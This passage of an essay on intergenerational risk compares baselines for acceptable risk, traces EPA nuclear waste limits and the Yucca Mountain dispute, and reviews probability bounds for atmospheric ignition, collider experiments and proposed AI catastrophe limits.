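"Ordinary life" is also vague, and its meaning tends to expand. People soon treat a new technology as part of normal life, and then every precaution that restricts it looks like a sacrifice. Barry's list of vital interests would give a narrower definition, covering a healthy life, raising a family, working at full capacity, and taking part in social and political life. He gives the vital interests of later people the same priority as those of the living, and puts both ahead of less important desires. On this reading, the invented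 generation couldn't defend its technology as a convenience, but it would have a much better case if the technology were the only way to feed everyone.

This baseline requires more knowledge than the others, because somebody has to estimate what each precaution would achieve and what people would give up for it. But it matches how people usually assign blame, which depends on whether someone could have done better.

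### The risk present people accept for themselves

Another approach is to set the baseline at the level of risk people today accept for themselves. If they knowingly live with that level, later generations might have no complaint about facing it too. This baseline is practical because researchers can ask people which risks they accept or observe which ones they take. According to Cochran, the US Environmental Protection Agency suggested using the risks acceptable to the present generation to decide how much danger from nuclear waste that generation could impose on later ones.

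Cochran rejects the suggestion because a fair decision would have to consider the preferences of everyone it affects, including later people. They may be more cautious than the living. People also usually accept a risk for what they get in return, and later people may get much less. A miner's choice to take a dangerous job for high wages doesn't show that people in his village a century later should accept the same danger from the abandoned mine.

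Bodde is more sympathetic to equal protection. He assumes that existing technology can protect the living adequately from radioactive waste, in which case later people could enjoy the same protection by continuing the same practices. He then lists ways in which this could fail:

- Later people might have to pay for the protection although others received most of the benefits, or they might want higher standards.
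- War or rapid climatic change might destroy their ability to maintain it.
- An attempt to spare them the work might go wrong and leave them with a harder problem.

Existential risk also differs from personal risk because it threatens everyone's life. A motorcyclist may accept a 1% chance of dying on the road. It doesn't follow that she would accept a 1% chance that everybody dies, or that her acceptance would do much to justify the risk to others.

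### The net change after subtracting dangers removed

A net-change baseline would subtract the dangers a generation removes from those it adds. Later people would have a complaint only if the result were above zero, because they face all the dangers together. For example, if a country closed its nuclear power stations because of the waste and burned more coal instead, later people would inherit less waste but more carbon dioxide. Bodde, writing in 1983, expected that any harm from carbon dioxide would come within fifty to two hundred years, much sooner than the main period of concern for the waste. He therefore thought that judging waste in isolation led to impractical policies.

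The result depends on the baseline. Meyer distinguishes two common ideas of harm, being worse off than before an act and being worse off than one would have been without it. In the invented example, they can lead to opposite conclusions. The generation began with a total risk of 2.1% per century, so a technology that adds 3% raises the century's total even if it removes every other danger. But if the old dangers would have grown to 6% without the technology, and the technology holds them at 2%, the human-made total is 5% instead of 6%. Under this second baseline, whether later people have a complaint depends on a forecast that nobody can check, because it describes a future that never happened.

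Both ideas of harm also face the non-identity problem. Meyer's solution is that an act can harm people by leaving them below a level they ought to have, even if they would never have lived without that act. A net-change baseline doesn't provide such a level, so it would have to compare the position of whoever lives in 2150 under each policy, as Rahul Kumar's general standpoints allow.

It is also unclear when preventing one harm can make up for causing another. Ekeli imagines a vaccine that seriously harms a very small number of people and saves many others from a deadly disease. He doubts that the duty not to cause harm must always take priority in such a case. The philosopher Tom Regan, whose argument Ekeli discusses, denies that a better overall result can justify harming innocent individuals.

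The people who gain from a choice and the people who suffer from it may live centuries apart. Ekeli quotes a scenario by the legal scholar Christopher Stone in which burning carbon freely benefits people for several generations. After about 200 years, the accumulated gases set off feedbacks with dire consequences for those then alive. A single net figure for the future would hide this conflict between earlier and later generations.

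Some economists would handle the delay by discounting, which gives future harms less weight the later they occur. Page illustrates their argument with an example. $100,000 could save two lives now through a short-term safety programme, or four lives in thirty years through a safer nuclear plant. At a discount rate of 7%, four lives in thirty years count as about half a life today, so the short-term programme wins. They reason that one could spend half the money to save one life now and invest the rest. The investment would grow to $381,000 in thirty years, enough to save more than seven lives through another short-term programme. Both generations would do better than with the safer plant.

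Page doubts that this argument works for very long periods and grave harms. It fails for extinction, because it requires somebody to be alive later to spend the money.

A generation may also want credit for dangers that it expects its technology to remove. Ekeli warns that new technology might be inadequate or create unexpected risks, and that large projects that markets don't reward also need political support that may never come. It would be safer to subtract a danger only once it is gone, or at least to reduce the credit by the chance that the danger will remain.

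### One example under all six baselines

The invented example needs a few more assumptions before all six baselines can apply to it. Suppose that earlier generations passed on a risk of 0.2%, averaged over ten centuries. Reasonable precautions could have cut the old dangers from 2% to 1%, and people don't need the new technology for a decent life. Those alive would accept a total human-made risk of up to 6% for themselves. The technology removes none of the old dangers, which would not have grown without it.

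| Baseline | Limit per century | Keeping the old dangers (2%) | Adding the technology (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural risk alone | 0.1% | Above | Above |
| Inherited risk | 2% | Within | Above |
| Past average | 0.2% | Above | Above |
| Least risk compatible with ordinary life | 1% | Above | Above |
| Risk present people accept | 6% | Within | Within |
| Net change | No increase | Within | Above, by 3 points |

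A generation that builds nothing new passes on a level of risk that is within three of the six baselines and above the other three. If it builds the technology, the risk is above every baseline except the risk people accept for themselves. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether later generations have a complaint, because they use different baselines.

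The result also depends on which risks are assumed to be avoidable. If the technology were necessary for a decent life and nobody could make it safer, the least-risk limit would rise from 1% to 4%. The generation would still exceed it, but only because it had failed to reduce the old dangers. If nobody could remove the old dangers, one might hold the generation responsible only for the 3% it added, which would still exceed the natural, inherited and past-average limits.

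### How a baseline can rise without limit

A baseline equal to inherited risk never rises if everyone obeys it exactly. But on the view that only an unusually large risk is unfair, there has to be some room above the usual level. Suppose people don't regard an increase as unusual unless it is more than half of the previous level. A human-made risk of 0.1% a century can then grow by a factor of 1.5 every century:

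0.1% × 1.5^10 ≈ 5.8%

After ten centuries the risk is nearly sixty times as high as at the start, although no generation raised it by an amount that people at the time would have thought unusual. The combined chance of a catastrophe during those ten centuries is about 16%. If the risk kept growing this way for another seven centuries, it would reach 98.5% per century.

Averaging over more generations slows the rise considerably. If each generation is allowed to pass on 1.5 times the average risk of all earlier ones, the risk after ten centuries is only about 0.37%. It still keeps growing, because each increase raises the next average. The risk people accept for themselves could rise similarly if they grew used to danger.

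Meyer mentions a related pattern that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the "tyranny of the contemporary". Each generation pursues modest benefits for itself, and together they do severe harm to everyone who comes later. A baseline that follows recent practice would make this harder to notice. One remedy is to choose a fixed reference date and measure every later increase from that date. Another is to apply Rawls's test and ask whether people would want all their predecessors to have used the same margin. People who inherited the 5.8% would presumably wish that none of their predecessors had used that margin.

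### How small constant risks accumulate

If the risk stays at 2% a century, the chance of getting through ten centuries without a catastrophe is 0.98^10, or about 82%. At 5% it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The expected time until a catastrophe is 5,000 years at 2% and 2,000 years at 5%. So if the technology in the example permanently raises the risk from 2% to 5%, it shortens that time by 3,000 years.

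Suppose the new danger is a step risk, with the extra 3% applying only to the first century, while people learn to control the technology. The risk then returns to 2%. The chance of getting through all ten centuries is 0.95 × 0.98^9, or about 79%, which is much closer to the 82% without the technology than to the 60% with a permanent danger.

The technology could even improve the chances over the whole period. If it lowered the risk in the nine later centuries from 2% to about 1.7%, it would make up for the dangerous first century. The same technology can fail a net-change test over one century and pass it over ten. The longer period includes more of the effects, but it also lets a generation justify endangering people born soon by promising safety to people born much later.

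One could avoid accumulation by setting a limit for the whole future and dividing it among generations. If the limit is 2% over ten centuries, an equal share is only about 0.2% per century. If the future is indefinite, the shares have to shrink over time. For example, a risk of 1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second and half the previous century's risk in each one after that would add up to 2%. But this gives the largest share to the people who happen to come first, and it isn't obvious that they deserve it.

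### What to compare a new technology with

The verdict also depends on the comparison class, the risks someone measures a new one against. A person could compare advanced AI with all existing technologies together or with one other dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. They could also add its risk to the other risks their generation passes on and judge the total.

Suppose that nuclear weapons account for 1.5 points of the 2% inherited risk in the example and all other technologies for 0.5. A new technology that adds 3% is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and than all the inherited technologies together. A technology that adds 1% is less dangerous than nuclear weapons and half as dangerous as all the inherited technologies together, so it looks acceptable by either comparison. Yet it raises the total from 2% to 3%. Five such technologies, each of which looks acceptable on its own,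 would raise the total to about 7%.

Bodde wanted later people to face no greater hazard from nuclear waste than from other technological threats. He imagines a smoker standing on a railway track as an express train approaches. Anyone who sees him should warn him about the train before the smoking. This is good advice about where to direct attention, but Bodde's standard is too permissive as a baseline because it lets each new danger be as large as the worst existing one. If twenty technologies each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe per century, the combined risk would be 18% per century.

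Comparing a new technology's risk with the combined risk of all technologies is even more lenient, because a single invention could double the total before its risk counted as unusual. For a rule about later people's complaints, the best baseline is the total risk a generation passes on, since later people have to live with the sum of the risks.

A limit on total risk doesn't determine who has to reduce their share. An AI company could say that governments should dismantle their warheads first, and governments could reply that the company should build something safer. Barry's view that people are responsible for what they choose but not for what they inherit offers a partial answer. It gives a reason to make those who introduce a new danger account for the risk they add, even if somebody else could lower the total more cheaply.

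## A legal baseline for nuclear waste

In 1985, with few precedents to guide it, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how many deaths buried nuclear waste could cause over the next 10,000 years. The waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel could cause at most 1,000 premature deaths from cancer, an average of one every ten years. The agency explained in the Federal Register (1985), the US government's official journal, that the waste would pose about the same risk to later people as the uranium ore would have if nobody had mined it. This is close to the neutrality that Cochran defended.

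### How the agency derived the limit

EPA first estimated what a repository could achieve. It modelled several designs like those the Department of Energy was considering, with the waste deep underground in mined rock. It estimated how much radioactive material would escape over 10,000 years, how it would spread, and how many people would die of cancer as a result. The last step assumed that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The projections ranged from about ten deaths to a little over a hundred.

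The agency then estimated how many deaths the ore needed for that much fuel would have caused if it had stayed in the ground. The estimates ranged from 10 to 100,000, depending on the assumptions. EPA described its limit of 1,000 as no higher than the midpoint of this range. On a logarithmic scale, 1,000 is the midpoint, since it is a hundred times the low estimate and a hundredth of the high one. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 50,000. If the low estimate is right, the limit allows a hundred times as many deaths as the ore would have caused.

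The ore comparison alone couldn't have produced the limit of 1,000, because any limit between 10 and 100,000 would have fallen within the range. EPA narrowed the choice using engineering projections. A limit of 1,000 was nearly ten times the highest projection for the model repositories, so the agency expected the national programme to meet it with little or no extra effort. It acknowledged that a rule based only on the best protection that technology could provide would have been significantly different. In effect, EPA combined a comparison with natural risk and a loose requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably achievable.

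Nobody can check a death toll 10,000 years in advance, and EPA called its own figure a speculative calculation for comparing risks. The legal limits apply instead to projected releases of radioactive material. EPA worked out how much of each substance would cause 1,000 deaths and rounded the amounts to the nearest power of ten. How much a repository may release depends on how likely the release is:

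| Chance of the release over 10,000 years | Amount allowed |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | The basic limit |
| Between 0.1% and 10% | Ten times the basic limit |
| Less than 0.1% | No limit |

The last row covers events such as a new volcano outside the known volcanic areas. EPA saw no public health benefit in regulating the consequences of such unlikely events.

### Objections to the ore comparison

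Most public comments accepted the agency's approach, but some pointed out that natural risks aren't always acceptable, since governments sometimes clean up natural radioactivity. They also noted that a repository could redistribute the risk. A repository collects a very large amount of radioactivity in one place, while ore deposits are scattered. EPA calculated that after several hundred or several thousand years, somebody who drank groundwater beside a repository might receive several rems of radiation a year. A common estimate of the average natural dose in the United States is 0.3 rem a year. Even if a repository caused the same total number of deaths as the ore, a few families could bear far more than their share of the risk.

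In response, EPA added a dose limit for individuals outside the area around the repository. For the first 1,000 years, the undisturbed repository could give them a whole-body dose of no more than 25 millirem a year. The agency estimated that a lifetime at that dose would carry a 0.05% chance of a fatal cancer. It didn't extend the limit to 10,000 years, because compliance would be hard to demonstrate and might require very expensive barriers.

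Other critics thought the rule was too strict. A subcommittee of EPA's Science Advisory Board recommended relaxing it at least tenfold, partly because society accepts larger risks from other activities. EPA kept the limit because repositories could meet it without a significant increase in cost.

EPA also wrote in the Federal Register that the rule set no precedent for acceptable risk to future generations, and specifically that nobody could use it to establish a principle of "no incremental risk". It said it might have chosen considerably different standards if repositories had performed worse. So the US government adopted something like neutrality between generations in one case where it was easy to achieve, but never as a general rule.

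### The 10,000-year cut-off in court

The EPA chose 10,000 years because that was long enough to distinguish good sites from poor ones and short enough that major geological changes were unlikely. Many commenters objected to ignoring everything after that, and some proposed periods of up to 500,000 years.

The cut-off became a legal problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress selected in 1987 as the only candidate site for a national repository. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) recounts the dispute. In 1992 Congress ordered the agency to write separate standards for the site, "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that it found no scientific basis for the 10,000-year cut-off. Some potentially important exposures might not occur for several hundred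 thousand years, and it thought the site's geology was stable enough for projections of about a million years. It recommended assessing the repository at the time of greatest risk.

EPA nevertheless kept the cut-off in its 2001 standards, which limited the dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years, measured for a hypothetical local resident whose way of life would lead to unusually high exposure. The Department of Energy had to publish projections for later periods but didn't have to meet a limit. Nevada and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

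In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the cut-off because it contradicted the Academy's advice. The ruling depended on the wording of the 1992 law. The court did not decide that people living 300,000 years from now have a right to protection, or consider whether 15 millirem was safe enough. If Congress had never asked for the Academy's advice, it could have left those people without any limit.

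### From natural background to a public dose limit

EPA first responded by proposing a much higher limit for the period from 10,000 to one million years. Its *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005) proposed 350 millirem a year, based on natural background radiation. People in Colorado receive about 700 millirem a year from natural sources, and EPA estimated that people in Amargosa Valley, the community near Yucca Mountain, receive about 350. The proposed limit equaled the difference, so a future Amargosa Valley resident who received the full limit from the repository would get no more radiation in total than people in Colorado already do.

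This argument is weaker than the one about uranium ore. In the ore comparison, mining removes one hazard from the ground and the repository replaces it with another. Under the 2005 proposal, the repository's radiation would add to the valley's natural radiation and could double the total.

The limit also depended on which state EPA chose. EPA preferred Colorado because it was western, fairly well populated and otherwise similar to Nevada. South Dakota's average of 963 millirem would have produced a limit of about 613. The agency also considered averaging the 32 states with more background radiation than Nevada, which gave a limit of roughly 200.

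Most people who commented on the 350 millirem limit opposed it. Some sent measurements from Amargosa Valley, and others pointed out that about 90% of its residents lived in mobile homes, which affects how much radon they breathe indoors. EPA concluded that no agreed way existed to turn such data into a limit. In 2008 it instead chose 100 millirem a year, the maximum that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for members of the public from human-made sources, excluding medical, occupational and accidental exposure. The 15 millirem limit for the first 10,000 years stayed in place.

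By the agency's conversion factor, the annual risk of fatal cancer is about 0.0009% at 15 millirem and about 0.006% at 100 millirem. Over seventy years, these risks add up to about 0.06% and 0.4%, so the later limit allows nearly seven times the risk.

### Whether distant people may receive weaker protection

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, endorse the principle that risks to future generations should be no greater than the risks people would accept today. This principle applies the baseline of present acceptance to waste. Vandenbosch and Vandenbosch, a nuclear chemist and a writer on nuclear waste policy, argue that EPA's two limits violate it. They ask why the agency didn't use 100 millirem for both periods if that limit really protects people.

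EPA replied that governments accept 100 millirem today and that the Academy had allowed for "some other expression" of fairness between generations. But the comparison with today's limit is questionable, because 100 millirem is meant to cover several sources together. The international commission recommends 30 millirem for waste disposal alone. EPA gave Yucca Mountain the whole allowance, reasoning that the area has no other significant human-made source and that nobody can predict future ones. This reasoning has the same flaw as judging each new technology separately, since people in the distant future may also be exposed to other sources.

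The agency's main defence was that long-term dose projections are uncertain. It built a simplified model of the site with an average projected dose of exactly 15 millirem after 10,000 years, then ran the model forward to the time of the highest dose. The gap between the low and high projections grew about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that over such periods no model could reliably distinguish a repository that met a 15 millirem limit from one that somewhat exceeded it.

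Vandenbosch and Vandenbosch answer with the example of a bridge. If engineers become less sure how badly a girder will corrode over a longer period, they should specify a stronger girder. By the same reasoning, more uncertainty calls for a stricter dose limit.

The example is persuasive about how much protection people deserve, because uncertainty about a dose doesn't make it less harmful to the person who receives it. EPA's argument is stronger on testing, because regulators compare the limit with the average of many projections, and a few very high results can pull that average up. As the projections spread out, a fixed limit can become harder to meet even if the most likely dose hasn't changed. The agency also argued in its 2005 proposal that a strict limit for the distant future could prevent nearer generations from adopting a workable solution. Later people might be worse off if the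 waste then stayed in surface stores that somebody always had to guard.

However, there is little sign that Yucca Mountain needed the weaker limit. In January 2008, months before EPA finished its rule, the Department of Energy published projections for the site. According to Vandenbosch and Vandenbosch, they showed at most about 0.25 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 millirem afterwards. The department planned to build the repository itself, but if its estimates were right, the site could have met the 15 millirem limit for the full million years.

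France handles the uncertainty differently. It applies a limit of 25 millirem for at least 10,000 years, after which regulators use the same number as a reference value and weigh it alongside other evidence. People in the distant future keep the same standard of protection, and only the way regulators judge compliance changes. EPA rejected that approach because it thought its task was to set a limit that the repository had to meet.

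Nevada sued again within weeks of the 2008 rule. The Department of Energy had applied for a construction licence that June, but it moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and the repository has never opened. No working repository has had to meet the million-year limit. A court sent the disposal standards in the general rule of 1985 back to EPA in 1987, Congress reinstated most of them in 1992, and EPA issued an amended version in 1993. These standards apply to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for military waste in New Mexico.

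### What carries over to AI

The EPA said in 1985 and again in 2008 that its nuclear waste standards were not a precedent for other situations. The standards were possible because nuclear waste has three features that advanced AI lacks.

The first is a natural counterpart that people can measure. Uranium ore would have harmed some people if it had stayed in the ground, so EPA could compare the harm from the waste with the harm from the ore. Building an AI system doesn't remove a natural hazard, though people might use the system to reduce other dangers. One could still compare the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but AI would add to that risk, as the waste would have under the abandoned proposal of 2005. Even for ore, whose radiation scientists can measure, the highest estimate of harm was 10,000 times the lowest.

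Nuclear waste can also do only limited harm. A badly designed repository could poison a region's groundwater, but it would not end humanity. EPA could therefore exempt releases with less than a 0.1% chance of happening from its limits. The same exemption would be indefensible for extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have lived later. Keeping expected deaths to 1,000 would require a probability of no more than about one in eight million.

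Finally, EPA had reason to think existing technology could do better than the limit, because the repositories it modeled would cause between about a hundredth and a ninth of the permitted deaths. No AI developer can show a comparable margin for systems far more capable than people, since there is no accepted method for calculating how likely such a system is to cause a catastrophe.

The agency's remark that it might have chosen different standards for worse repositories doesn't justify a looser limit for AI. By 1985 the country already had large stocks of spent fuel that had to go somewhere, and a limit that no repository could meet would have left the waste in temporary storage. A developer who can't meet a limit for a future AI system can decide not to build it.

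The qualitative parts of the 1985 rule carry over to AI more easily because they don't depend on a natural counterpart or an exact probability. EPA didn't trust its calculations enough to rely on them alone, so it added requirements that would limit the damage if they were wrong. Designers can't count on anyone guarding the site for more than 100 years. They must use several kinds of barrier, in case one performs worse than expected. People must also be able to recover most of the waste for a reasonable period after disposal. For AI, these requirements would rule out a system that was safe only if every later generation supervised it, or one that people couldn't shut down after discovering a mistake.

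## Probability limits for experiments that might end the world, and for AI

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicists then had to decide how small a chance of killing everyone was small enough, a question that the EPA could avoid with nuclear waste.

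### Igniting the atmosphere

Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, soon calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. A 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in detail. The reaction can spread through air only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the three physicists found that the losses always exceeded the gains.

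Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose at least 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, according to the report's abstract, which Today I Found Out quotes in *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The ratio fell to 1.6 only at temperatures far higher than any bomb then planned could produce.

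The measurements came after the first bomb test, which took place in July 1945. As bombs grew, the estimated margin of safety shrank, and in the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. The group's original conclusion was right, but it still rested on untested assumptions when the first bomb exploded.

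Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis and a "red team" could have made the best case for stopping. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone.

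His main evidence that such calculations can fail is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the form of lithium they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with about three times the predicted force. They had spent longer on the yield calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then.

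### The origin of "three in a million"

Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly less, so the work continued. Buck published this number, the best known in the story, in a 1959 magazine article, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

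No known calculation produced such a figure. Kent (2000) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe rejected the number twice, with different explanations. After a radiation physicist repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975, Bethe wrote to the journal that ignition was impossible. Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe also accused Buck of having "completely misunderstood" Compton. But when Kent contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected the article.

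The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives Compton's odds as one in three million, a ninth of the risk in Buck's article.

If Buck quoted him accurately, Compton treated three in a million as roughly the largest acceptable risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. He accepted that wartime risk because Germany might have built a bomb first. Yet he also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out any risk, so it is hard to know what limit he had in mind.

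### Cosmic rays as evidence about colliders

A similar fear arose in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The main worry was about strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a small negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, might absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical arguments that this couldn't happen, and also looked for evidence from nature.

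Cosmic rays provide some limits on the probability that a collider experiment causes a disaster. These fast particles constantly strike everything in the galaxy, often with more energy than any collider can produce. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how RHIC's defenders argued that if such collisions could set off a disaster, they would have destroyed the Moon long ago. Physicists estimate the limit by comparing the number of collisions on the Moon over 4.5 billion years with the number planned for the collider. If the Moon has survived a million times as many, the chance of disaster at the collider is probably no more than about one in a million.

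This reasoning has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it makes flies off at nearly the speed of light and may well break up in the many collisions it goes through before coming to rest. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave a strangelet almost still, which would make it much more likely to grow. The physicist Arnon Dar and colleagues made this point in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They added that even the traditional argument from the Moon only limited the risk to about one in a thousand over five years.

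Dar's group turned instead to collisions between cosmic rays in open space, which should produce some slow strangelets. Forming stars would eventually absorb these strangelets, which could then make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a limited number of exploding stars, so slow strangelets must be rare or harmless. The group calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million for RHIC's planned ten years of operation. A panel that Brookhaven had asked to review the danger derived its own bounds from the Moon. In the panel's revised report, these bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

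### Why Kent found the bounds too weak

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. If current theories are correct, the risk is zero. Kent asks whether the limits would be reassuring enough by themselves if the theories were wrong. He suggests assuming that the risk is exactly at the limit and asking whether one would still run the experiment.

About six billion people were alive when he wrote. Multiplying the population by the limit that Dar's group calculated gives the expected number of deaths:

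6,000,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 120

Most people ignore a risk of 2 in 100 million to themselves, which for an American is comparable to the annual risk of dying in a shark attack. But Kent thinks the US government would never have approved RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public, the expected number of deaths from a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone. On the usual assumptions of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. The bound therefore could not show that the experiment was acceptably safe. The weakest of the Brookhaven panel's revised bounds allows 60,000 expected deaths.

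Kent multiplies the bound by the world's population to measure how serious the risk is. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called this multiplication "absurd", which would be a reasonable objection if Kent were predicting 120 deaths. Anyone who rejects the measure needs another way to compare a tiny chance of killing billions with a larger chance of killing a few.

The physicists had also made mistakes in describing their results. Dar's group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that period, a limit of 2 in a billion a year adds up to about 100%, so the bound would be consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven panel first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left a "comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent (2000) recounts in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at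 RHIC* that the panel, in its revised report, declined to say what risk would be acceptable and admitted that strangelets with certain unfortunate properties would invalidate all the bounds.

### Radiation rules, later generations and asteroids

Kent looked for a stricter standard in how governments treat other dangers. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. The rule protects the people most exposed to a site, and Kent assumes a typical accident would kill about five of them. Killing six billion people is roughly a billion times worse, so he divides the permitted probability by a billion. This gives a limit of 1 in 10^15 a year, and he thinks the actual risk should be far below that.

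This calculation counts only people already alive. Kent then counts future lives as Bostrom does, but with about 10 billion people alive at a time instead of one billion. That makes 10^17 lives, or ten million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year. He sees no good reason to value a stranger alive today more than one who will live later, and notes that the British board also required equal protection for people living at any time in the future.

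The board's rule gives Kent's argument less support than it needs. The rule protects people who will exist and might be exposed to radiation, but most of the 10^17 lives he counts would never begin if humanity went extinct. On the person-affecting view, those people would have no complaint, and Kent grants that it is hard to say who bears the loss. His first limit has a different weakness. If regulators choose one in a million partly because waste sites can achieve it, as the EPA did with its limit, the figure doesn't measure how much a death matters, and dividing it by a billion won't produce a reliable limit for extinction.

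Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, preferred to compare the risk with natural hazards. Kent puts the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth at about 1 in 100 million a year, and the chance that one will cause extinction at perhaps a tenth of that. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below 1 in a billion a year. This is another form of the natural-risk baseline, and RHIC's bound of 2 in a billion a year would narrowly fail it.

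Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes. He also notes that asteroid impacts may be avoidable, since people can develop ways to deflect asteroids.

Kent took the objection about benefits more seriously. Physics experiments might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and the chance of that could be much larger than 1 in 10^15. But this is an argument that the benefits justify the risk, not that the risk is negligible, and physicists had not defended RHIC by appealing to its benefits. Kent wanted laboratories to agree on acceptable risk limits before planning a dangerous experiment, and to include experts who had no stake in the experiment.

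### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a probability far below Kent's limits may offer little reassurance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then:

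(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Uncertainty about an argument could also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the argument by Dar's group has about thirty steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a hundred thousand times the bound.

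The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, everyone able to ask the question would live on one that had survived. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year. The result was reassuring, but it depended on another complicated argument, including a model of how fast planets form.

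The chance of error matters less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a black hole that consumed the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous black holes naturally. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the three arguments together much stronger than any one alone.

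They still thought it insufficient. If CERN could accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety report was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. The same problem affects a much smaller figure that Mangano mentioned in a talk, less than 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies a remark by the physicist Lisa Randall to that figure: a low estimate means little if the uncertainty about its assumptions is much larger.

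Critics replied that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to cause a disaster. This answer works for pencils but is harder to apply to colliders, where the possible disasters were speculative but specific enough for physicists to make calculations about them.

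### Limits proposed for AI

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the risk from AI should be under 0.001% a century. With eight billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 80,000 expected deaths. The limit is also a hundred times the one under the asteroid test. It makes most sense as a fixed ceiling on total risk, because neither Kent's method of counting deaths nor the comparison with asteroids would produce it.

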